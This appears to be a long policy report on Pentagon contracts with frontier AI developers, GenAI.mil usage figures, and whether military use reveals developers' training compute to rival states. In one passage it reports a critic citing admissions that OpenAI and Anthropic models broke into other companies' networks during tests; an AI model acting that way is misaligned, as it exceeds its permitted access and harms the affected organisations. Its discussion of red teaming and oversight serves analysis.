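# What military use of frontier AI tells governments, and what rival states would need to know

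## Frontier AI in the military and the questions rivals ask

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and since 2024 the United States has run some of them on classified military networks. A government that does this learns how well the models work, what its staff use them for and how securely the hosting company keeps them. A rival state that fears an AI race wants to know instead how much computing power a developer (the company that trains a model) is putting into its next model, whether the training has started, and what the best model inside the company can already do. Most of the public evidence comes from American contracts, which are the best documented, and other defence ministries may buy on different terms.

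In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters what users of the Maven Smart System thought of three companies' models. Maven is a platform for command and intelligence work from the software company Palantir. He said its users liked the newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and had found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A defence ministry can learn this kind of thing as a customer. But response speed depends mainly on the size of the model, the chips that run it and the number of people sharing them, so Grok's lead does not show whether xAI had begun training a successor. Michael may know that from another source, but he would not have learned it by watching analysts use Grok.

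### How a model is made and where it runs

A training run is the computation that produces or substantially improves a model. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Four quantities determine that total: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak the run achieves, and the length of the run. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40 per cent of that peak for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A user can't observe any of these four quantities by typing questions into the finished model.

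Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference. Anyone with the model's weights and enough suitable chips can do it without the developer's help, which is why governments worry about the theft of weights. Besides the models it deploys to customers, a developer has internal models that they cannot use. It can also give some customers access to a model that others cannot use. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, before the public could. A government may therefore have access to more advanced models than the public does, but still see only what the developer has chosen to offer it.

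The American military keeps its most sensitive work on separate networks. NIPRNet is unclassified and connects to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains that SIPRNet, which carries classified material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material, have no connection to outside networks. A model that serves analysts on a closed network therefore has to run on machines inside it. The government can watch that inference closely, but a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Grok was trained earlier and somewhere else.

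The Pentagon rates cloud services by impact level, which combines the sensitivity of the information with the harm that would follow from its exposure, corruption or loss. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines the levels, and its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) lists levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 5 is the highest for restricted but unclassified information, and level 6 covers classified information up to secret. That edition has no level 7, and DISA refers users to cloud services from the intelligence agencies for anything above secret. An older edition had a section on services beyond level 6, but its editors deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*.

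The Pentagon uses the phrase "Impact Level 7", but journalists differ on what it means. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* uses it for top-secret information. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, while DW says levels 6 and 7 together go only up to secret. DefenseScoop's reading makes the most sense because level 6 already goes up to secret, so level 7 would otherwise add nothing. However, this reading is based on common usage, not a published standard.

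### From four agreements to eight

Anthropic was the first frontier developer whose models were used in classified American work. In February 2026, its Claude model was still the only one in the military's classified systems, according to Axios reporting cited in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*.

By then the Pentagon had broadened its list of suppliers on paper. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may pay, and it may end up paying far less. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal rather than answering a single question. The awards were other transaction agreements for prototypes, a type of US defence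 contract that sits outside most standard procurement rules, so the two sides negotiate most of the terms. The government's negotiators can ask for a duty to report on training, but they cannot count on a standard clause to impose one if they forget to ask or the company refuses.

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members and civilian staff access to commercial models at level 5. By the following May, the department counted more than 1.3 million users. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

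The larger step on the classified side came on 1 May 2026, when the War Department (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These companies do different jobs. OpenAI and Google train frontier models, as does SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. A company that only hosts someone else's model on a military network can report on its own security, and its military contract gives it no particular reason to know about the developer's next training run. (The same company may rent the developer its training machines, but that is a separate commercial deal.)

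Having an agreement also did not mean that a company's system was already working. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The announcements did not give start dates or dollar amounts, and DefenseScoop could not determine which companies had security clearance to operate on the classified networks.

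Anthropic was not among the eight. It had refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using its products. The department missed that deadline. In the autumn of 2026 an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* includes the same statement from a spokesperson. But the BBC's report, which also ran as MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people familiar with the matter who said the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

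Michael's later wording was narrower than the official statement. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities", according to a repost of the interview, Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The safest description is therefore that the Pentagon says it has stopped. Journalists could ask Pentagon officials directly whether the department still used a particular commercial product, and the answers still did not quite match. A foreign government would find it much harder to learn about an unannounced training run at a private company.

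### Confidence-building measures and verification

States faced this sort of uncertainty during the Cold War and came to rely on confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading each other. Rivals set up direct telephone lines for crises, invited observers to military exercises and exchanged data on troop movements. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that such measures have "no legal reinforcement" and that a state can withdraw from one in protest. That makes them weak, but also easier to agree on than a treaty.

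Hotlines and notification arrangements between rivals have a mixed record when relations are strained. After invading Ukraine, Russia kept notifying the United States of missile launches under a data exchange that dates from the Cold War. But in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused to take a hotline call from the US defence secretary.

Verification means that one party checks whether another party's statements or conduct are as claimed. Suppose a government announces that no developer on its territory is conducting a training run above a certain size. The announcement may build some confidence, but verification starts only when the rival, or an inspector the rival trusts, can test it against evidence that the announcing government does not control. In practice, confidence-building and verification overlap. The Open Skies Treaty, for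 example, built confidence by letting its members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory and check for themselves.

The main early attempt to apply these ideas to frontier AI was a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted. Its proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, propose six measures:

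- Crisis hotlines, which rivals could use to work out who or what had caused a military escalation.
- Incident sharing, meaning the exchange of reports on accidents and near misses, as airlines already do.
- Model, transparency and system cards, in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, its limitations and the results of safety tests.
- Content provenance and watermarks, which help people tell whether AI produced or altered a piece of content.
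- Collaborative red teaming, in which testers from several parties try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and table-top exercises, which rehearse a crisis.
- Dataset and evaluation sharing.

The 2023 list mostly covers finished models, their outputs and the crises they might cause. It omits reports of training compute and notice of training runs in progress, both of which a state worried about a race would want early. The workshop's participants did note that attempts to detect misuse had concentrated on hardware, because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. They thought hardware controls alone would probably not be enough to prevent misuse.

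Shoker and colleagues also acknowledge the weakness of system cards. A card often describes the base model, while the public gets a version with further safety training, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce the results. The problem is worse between adversaries, because each may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Their partial remedy is joint red teaming, which they argue in the 2024 essay can show what a model does without revealing how the developer built it. They also concede that testers never have time to find everything a large model can do. The result depends on elicitation, which is the tools, prompts and effort used to bring out a model's abilities, and a test covers only the model the developer provides.

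According to the proceedings, most developers of frontier AI models are private companies. A defence ministry that buys a model is therefore a customer, and the facts a rival cares about belong to its supplier. During the Cold War, by contrast, a ministry that offered data on its own troops already had the data.

### Two steps from a developer to a rival state

Information that a defence contract prompts a developer to share can therefore reassure a rival state only if the developer gives it to the home government and that government then gives it to the rival. The home government here is the one that buys the developer's models and in whose jurisdiction the developer works.

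The first step can fail because nobody collected the information. The Pentagon examines what goes onto its networks, but for its own purposes. Under DISA's rules, officials first assess whether a cloud service is secure enough to hold military data, and the military office that wants to use the service then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In October 2026 Michael ordered a wider review of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* lists topics including facilities, network access, security approvals and purchasing rules. These checks are sensible for a buyer, and a review of how to adopt AI has no obvious reason to cover a supplier's future training. The Pentagon can therefore buy and host a model successfully without collecting the facts a rival wants.

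Governments can learn about models through testing as well as through defence contracts. An executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary testing under the National Security Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing before release would let officials see a model before ordinary customers do, but still after most of its training. A developer might also never submit a model it meant to keep for itself.

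At the second step, the home government may keep quiet. States are reluctant to reveal their capabilities, and they usually want something back when they do. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary who now works on national security at OpenAI, told a conference on US-China military competition in November 2026 to "be very aware" of what information to expect in return for what one shares. The Pentagon has lately told even its own public less. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, it cut the office's leadership page to two names and declined to confirm who runs Maven. A government this guarded with its own press seems unlikely to volunteer a training schedule to a rival.

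A rival may not believe what the home government tells it. If officials in Washington pass on a compute figure from a developer, the rival has to trust both the company's arithmetic and Washington's motives. The developer could publish the figure directly, but the rival would be no better able to check it.

A Fudan University page describes the American move onto classified networks as "an enduring system for generating military AI capabilities", one that the military can keep upgrading. This is an academic interpretation from Shanghai, not an official Chinese assessment, but it is a reasonable inference from the public announcements. How fast the upgrades come will depend on models still in training, which a list of companies and network levels does not reveal.

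## What the released Pentagon contracts entitle the government to learn

When the Pentagon announced its AI agreements, it named the companies and the networks but did not explain what the companies had promised to tell it. Some of those promises became public in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the news site had sued for under the US Freedom of Information Act. The papers show that officials can ask four developers for briefings on their models and for forecasts about future ones. But none of the wording the article quotes requires a developer to report its training compute or give notice of a training run.

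### What the government released

The documents concern the 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. The government blacked out much of the text before releasing them. Sam Biddle's Intercept article links to copies posted online by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit. Biddle quotes mostly short passages, which can omit a definition or condition that changes their meaning. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI for using its articles to train ChatGPT, which is a reason to rely more on the quoted contract language than on the commentary around it.

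OpenAI's agreement is the best documented of the four. It began on 16 June 2025, according to the copy of the award record in HigherGov's procurement database, *HQ08832590012*, a month before the Pentagon announced all four awards together. An amendment has since extended it by a year, to June 2027. The Pentagon awarded it as a fixed amount, and the record lists it as exempt from federal cost accounting standards. A company paid a fixed amount doesn't normally have to show its customer what it spends on chips, so officials are unlikely to learn about training compute from the bills.

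The released papers leave large gaps. OpenAI's is the only contract they include for use on classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. The papers also do not cover the five companies that joined in May 2026 without a 2025 award. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the May agreements covered. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the Pentagon in July that it had given "no details of the breadth or substance of the contracts" beyond permission for "lawful operational use".

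OpenAI has had at least one other military contract. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million agreement for "AI platform training", which sounds like lessons for staff rather than model training. HigherGov lists it as a one-year agreement from October 2025. A promise missing from the prototype agreements could therefore appear in another contract, though probably not in one for staff lessons.

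### What officials can ask the companies to explain

The Intercept describes five kinds of contract term that can bring information to the Pentagon:

| Contract term | What an official could ask for | Does it cover future models? | Measured data or a briefing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | How frontier models perform, how customers use them and where the technology is heading | Yes, through general projections | Briefing |
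| Risk forecasting | What coming models may do and what could go wrong | Yes, explicitly | Forecast |
| Tabletop exercises | How company staff would expect a crisis to unfold | Only if the scenario includes them | Discussion |
| Embedded engineers | Help with setting up and using the system | Not in the quoted wording | Practical advice |
| Testing and refinement | How a model does on national-security tasks | Possibly, if the company is developing a military version | Probably test results |

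The information-sharing provision appears in all four agreements. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on those plans and offer briefings of their own. The listed topics include "frontier AI model performance" and "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation".

If an official asked OpenAI under this provision how well its models find flaws in software, the company could bring benchmark scores, and the official would learn something useful. But the quoted wording lets the company choose the model, the test and the amount of detail. Because the list of topics ends in "or", the company could also argue that a case study of one customer fulfilled its promise. A projection of future trends can describe the whole industry without mentioning the company's own next model.

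The Intercept also reports that the companies agreed to provide access to their "best" large language models, though "best" is the reporter's word and not a quotation. If the contract means the best model on sale, the Pentagon gets roughly what other large customers get. If it includes models the company hasn't released, officials have a claim to see them, which would answer one of a rival state's main questions. The narrower meaning seems more likely, because a developer would want much more detailed terms before giving a customer an unfinished model.

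Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings. The Pentagon can therefore learn about foreign AI from a supplier that a rival state is trying to learn about.

The Pentagon relies on briefings because of the way it buys AI. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the military mostly rents access to commercial models and so has limited capacity to oversee the models, their algorithms and their data pipelines. It therefore has to ask a model's owner how the model works. The information-sharing provision gives officials regular opportunities to ask, but the reported text does not give them a right to inspect the company's records.

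### Forecasts about the next model

The risk-forecasting term comes closest to what a rival state wants to know. The companies agreed to take part in "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict the dangers their own products might pose. According to the contracts, this benefits the Pentagon by helping it better understand "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features", so that it can "avoid strategic surprise". That wording covers more than the models the military already uses. An official could reasonably ask a developer what its next model will be able to do in a cyber operation, roughly when the model will be ready, and which risks worry the company's own testers.

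OpenAI had publicly offered something similar. The Washington Times' *OpenAI scores $200 million contract* reports that the company's new government programme was meant to give agencies custom models and insight into its future plans. A defence ministry can therefore learn about more than finished products. If OpenAI and the other companies share their plans well, American officials will have some warning of new capabilities before the public does.

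A developer can give the government a useful forecast without disclosing the facts behind it. In a hypothetical briefing, a developer might tell officials that its next model is due in the spring and will probably find software flaws that the current one misses. The officials would still not know how many chips were training the model, how long those chips had been running or whether the company planned a larger run for the summer. An official could ask for these details, but the quoted wording does not settle whether the company must provide them. The official might argue that a very large training run is exactly the kind of strategic surprise that the contract is meant to prevent. The company could reply that it had promised a forecast of risks, not a report on its computing.

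Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the forecasts depend on companies' reports about themselves. She told The Intercept that developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as "a purported AI arms race". She also pointed to recent admissions by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests, and questioned whether such companies should help design safeguards. She considers it a conflict of interest for a company to judge the risks of its own product, and thinks the public would do better to rely on independent assessment.

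Her objection is especially important for a forecast about an AI race. A developer has a reason to describe foreign competitors as close behind if it wants more government money, and to play down what its next model can do if it fears new rules. Officials can correct for some of this by comparing past forecasts with the models that later come out. After a few releases they would know how much to trust each company. They could not do this with a model the company never released. An independent assessor couldn't either without access to that model, which the reported terms do not provide.

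### Exercises, engineers and tests

The agreements also commit engineers and policy experts from all four companies to tabletop exercises with the Pentagon. An official might build one around the theft of a model's weights and learn how quickly the company expects to notice. If the scenario involved a more capable future model, the company's staff might reveal what they think that model could do. But they could also play the whole exercise using assumptions the Pentagon supplied. Officials could treat what the staff say as evidence of how they think, but not as a measurement of any model.

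Embedded engineers give the government more regular contact with the company. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside government staff as they set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, which run American military operations in a region or field. An officer could ask one of these engineers why a model had failed at a task and get an answer the same day. The engineer may also have heard about the next model, but the contract term covers help with the system the military already has, and informal conversation does not entitle the government to know the company's plans.

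*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator who writes as thezvi, reports from public and private sources that Anthropic's engineers also worked with the military, helped to deploy Claude and could monitor requests to it. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed that access or the Pentagon merely allowed it. The distinction matters because officials can withdraw a permission more easily than a contractual right. Likewise, a company can more easily stop sharing information when no contract requires it to share.

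Contact with the military does not necessarily keep a company's leaders informed either. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a particular American airstrike in Iran. The contracts provide for a two-way exchange, but each side still has important gaps in its knowledge of the other.

Joint testing is the most likely source of actual measurements. All four agreements describe the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This could mean giving a model a set of military problems, scoring its answers, adjusting it and testing it again. The Pentagon can supply the problems, since its side of the information-sharing provision includes test datasets. It would then have scores on military tasks it chose itself,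 which are better evidence than a company presentation. Vincent reported in September 2026 that the department had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, so at least some of this refinement has happened.

These tests would still cover only the models a company supplied for them. The Pentagon may also lack the time to do them properly. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf points out that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts' schedules. She adds that the department had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing.

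Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the department should have said more plainly that it was working, or would work, with each company to understand how it tests and red-teams its models. This would be valuable because developers often test models before release, so an official who understood those tests could ask for results from a model that was not yet on sale. Shanahan was recommending this, however, not describing a right he had found in the contracts.

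### OpenAI's amendments in early 2026

OpenAI's agreement expanded in early 2026 as the Pentagon prepared to use its models on classified networks. One version of the agreement, labelled "P00003", is disputed. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle reports that this version lists the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver. The document defines mission models as models that OpenAI designs for national security and that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they rarely turn down a request. Both sides signed a separate page on 6 February that indicates they agreed to an expanded P00003.

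OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft and said that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the wording. The government's account changed several times:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer.
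- A Pentagon official then suggested that it might be a draft, but could not explain why the department had released it.
- Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His statement would be true even if the two sides had signed terms containing the phrase in February and later replaced them. OpenAI goes further and says it has never agreed to such language. The published papers can't show who is right without the final P00003.

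Testing matters more than refusal rates for what the government can learn. The contract of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about testing, evaluating and refining mission models. The two sides therefore seem to have kept some form of testing, but the government blacked out all the text under the heading, so the public cannot see which models are tested, who runs the tests or who keeps the results.

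The February contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The title could refer to officials checking OpenAI's work, OpenAI checking how the military uses its models, or both. Either way, "system" suggests the product the military is using, not the computers on which OpenAI trains new models. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but little can be concluded from that yet because the government had not released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

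OpenAI published some of its contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* on 28 February 2026, and added further terms on 2 March. The published passages mostly set out what the military may do with the system. It may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and not for deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also says that its models run only in the cloud and that it keeps full control over the "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model.

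One published passage does call for evidence about performance, citing a Pentagon directive that requires autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before deployment. Officials could learn a lot from the results about a drone or a targeting tool that includes an OpenAI model. But the tests would cover a complete weapon or support system, and would happen only after OpenAI had finished training the model inside it.

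OpenAI says its cloud arrangement will let it check independently that the military respects the agreed limits, and that it will run and update the software that does the checking. OpenAI may therefore be the first to get much of the detailed information about how these safeguards perform. The Pentagon would have to request that information or collect its own records of how staff use the model.

According to OpenAI's March update, the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to discuss "emerging AI capabilities", so officials might hear about a new capability there before they could buy a model that had it. But OpenAI describes the group as a forum for dialogue and does not mention any duty to share particular information there.

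The same update came two days after OpenAI's original post and added explicit language on surveillance, which shows that the parties can change their agreement quickly when they want to. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that any service to intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would require "a follow-on modification". A modification could also add a duty to report on training. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* credits the company with releasing the extra terms but argues that the public needs more information before it can trust the safeguards.

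### Could the redactions hide a duty to report training?

Several of the redacted passages could contain such a duty. Later versions of the agreements list new deliverables, whose descriptions the government withheld on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A regular report on a developer's training compute could plausibly be withheld on both grounds. The government also says that it released the wrong version of P00003, although The Intercept had asked only for final documents and none of the papers carried a draft label. If it did, other papers in the collection may also differ from what the companies signed.

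Still, there are reasons to doubt that the blacked-out text contains such a duty. The visible headings and terms concern testing, engineers, briefings and oversight of the system. The agreements are for prototypes that help the military make decisions, so an official drafting them would have had little reason to ask for a supplier's training schedule. The forecasting term also suggests there is no such duty, because officials would have less need for exercises to anticipate the next model if the companies already had to tell the Pentagon about each large training run.

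The 2025 agreements therefore probably do not require developers to disclose their compute or announce their training runs. The classified agreements that followed are harder to judge, since the public has only a heavily redacted version of OpenAI's and has not seen Google's or xAI's. The forecasting terms do concern future models, and they can give American officials an early and perhaps useful idea of what is coming, in the company's own words.

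Even that channel depends on a working relationship. Anthropic agreed to provide the same kinds of briefings and forecasts in 2025, but the Pentagon later designated it a supply chain risk and says it has stopped using the company's products. A federal judge overturned the designation in August 2026, according to The Intercept. It is unclear whether Anthropic still gives the Pentagon the briefings it promised. A government that relied on contracts to follow progress in AI could lose its information about a leading developer because of an unrelated dispute.

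On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued new templates for AI contracts to enforce the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relies on DefenseScoop's account of the Pentagon's memo, reports that compliance is mandatory and that the templates include standard wording on the documents a vendor must provide. Under the White House rules, a vendor that builds on another company's model may have to reveal its filters, its hidden instructions to the model and any further training it has done. The rules exempt national security systems but encourage agencies to apply them there where practicable. The reported requirements would help an official judge whether a model's answers are politically neutral, but they do not include disclosing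 how much compute was used to train it.

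## What use on military networks shows about performance, usage and security

The Pentagon can learn about a model it already runs without waiting for a briefing from the developer. Its portal counts the people who sign in, its officers see how long tasks take, and its security staff inspect the machines. This information is very useful to a customer, but it covers only finished models.

### What the GenAI.mil figures count

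The fullest official figures date from 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon announced its eight suppliers for classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months, generating "tens of millions of prompts" and deploying "hundreds of thousands of agents".

The 1.3 million figure counts everyone who has ever used the portal, including people who tried it once and never came back, so it can only go up. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported the same kind of total, one million "unique users", two months after launch. In July, Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* reported a further rise.

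A September figure is more informative because it covers a single week, which leaves out people who had lost interest by then. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. Grok and ChatGPT had joined the portal at the end of August, though, so some of the 2 million may have come to try the new models.

Officials sometimes blur the difference between people who have tried the portal and people who use it regularly. In June, Emil Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Later that month, the Department of War (2026) said just over 1.6 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. Both statements can be true only if almost everyone who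 had ever used the portal was using AI daily.

The prompt totals make that hard to believe. The June announcement again gave "tens of millions" of prompts, which presumably means fewer than 100 million. Even 100 million prompts, spread over 1.6 million people and six months, would be about 62 each, or two to three a week. Use will have varied widely around that average, since many of those people joined late and some will have used the portal heavily. Still, the average suggests that the typical user used it only occasionally.

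The agent count is a looser measure of use. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). In Google Cloud's examples, one agent drafts action items after a team call and another breaks a large goal into a checklist. Someone could set up an agent like that for one meeting and never use it again, and the official totals do not separate such agents from ones that a unit relies on every day.

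In September an anonymous official gave Vincent a much less impressive account. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents," the official said, adding that the tool could not work inside an email inbox either. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model. Without one, staff have to type or paste requests into the portal.

This was one person's complaint, and it doesn't prove that the official totals are wrong. In July, the department's own task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The official who complained may have lacked a permission that others had, or may have meant something more ambitious by "agent", such as a program that reads incoming messages and acts on them. Saving a set of instructions in the portal can be enough to add to the official count.

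The figures also reflect how hard managers pushed staff to use the portal. When GenAI.mil opened in December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted it through posters and an email to the workforce, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Fortune (2026) cites earlier reporting that the launch was hasty and took some staff by surprise. By April, Glassman was telling DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into the portal. Another official who spoke to Vincent had required staff to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Staff under orders like that may use the portal because it helps them or because they expect their boss to ask whether they did.

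In her July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) criticized the department's announcement for offering only the quantity of use as evidence of success. Glassman had partly conceded the point in April, when he called the number of users "an interesting indicator" but said he cared more about efficiency, which would not necessarily have "cold, hard metrics".

None of these counts covers classified work, because GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform, as Breaking Defense notes. A foreign reader could easily miss this. The Fudan University page, drawing on a January Pentagon press release, describes the portal as offering models at impact level 5 "and above", which would include secret material. The May announcement put the GenAI.mil totals directly below the news about classified networks, but gave no user count for those networks.

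Accounts also conflict on how staff use AI on classified networks. Michael said in June that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help decide when to strike a target someone else had chosen. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes including "target identification". The Pentagon may be able to settle the question from its own records, but the public cannot. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted in May that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools.

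Within the department, usage records are more useful than the headline totals because they show managers which units keep coming back. Michael said his staff do case studies of the most useful applications and spread them. The records also help the Pentagon plan its own AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure, for which it has requested close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027. But they cover only the military's own demand, and prompt counts don't contain the information needed to estimate a developer's training compute.

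### How well the models do particular jobs

The military has better evidence about performance where a unit has timed a job with and without AI. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives two examples. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

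A commander could reasonably try the same tool elsewhere after seeing results like these. But Hetrick was describing his own team's work, and conference speakers tend to talk about their successes. He also gave times but not error rates. If an officer had to spend another 30 hours checking the cyber agent's output, the time saved would be a good deal smaller, though most of it would remain.

Army Cyber Command has a more systematic approach. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in October that staff check the agents' work every day, retrain them when necessary and let them do more on their own as they prove reliable. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the effort began in April with a handful of roles, including exploitation analysts and data engineers. If the command records each correction, it will learn how often an agent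 makes mistakes on a particular Army network. The developer may lack comparable data because it can't easily reproduce that network or the people who work on it.

Michael's comparison of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude on Maven, by speed and user preference, is weaker evidence. He did not say how many users he meant, what they had asked the models to do or how often each model had been wrong. He said Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, so these users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. He was also defending the switch, telling reporters it had "been great" while the department was in court with Anthropic.

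Speed and preference are still worth knowing. An analyst with two minutes to understand a report may do better with a quick answer than with a slightly better one that arrives too late. Michael also said the models had "different attributes depending on the mission". To find out which model was more accurate, testers would have to give each one the same tasks and documents, hide the companies' names from the graders and count the mistakes. Warren asked Hegseth what internal testing of this kind the department does. The Pentagon may well do some, since its contracts provide for joint testing and briefings on performance, but Michael cited none.

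It may not do enough. In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub (2026) question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor systems owned by private companies. They add that the department has sharply cut its testing and evaluation of major weapons systems. Their report for the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter oversight, is mainly about AI in warfighting, so the criticism applies more strongly to Maven than to a tool that drafts meeting notes.

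### Why good test results can still understate a model

Even a careful comparison on Maven would show only how well the models did those jobs with those tools, not the most they could do. Results depend on elicitation, so the same model can look mediocre in a plain chat window and excellent with better software around it.

The official who complained about GenAI.mil said that, at home with a personal Claude subscription, they could finish in 20 minutes work that took four hours on government systems. Some of the difference may come from using a different model, but the official blamed the lack of an API, agents and access to email.

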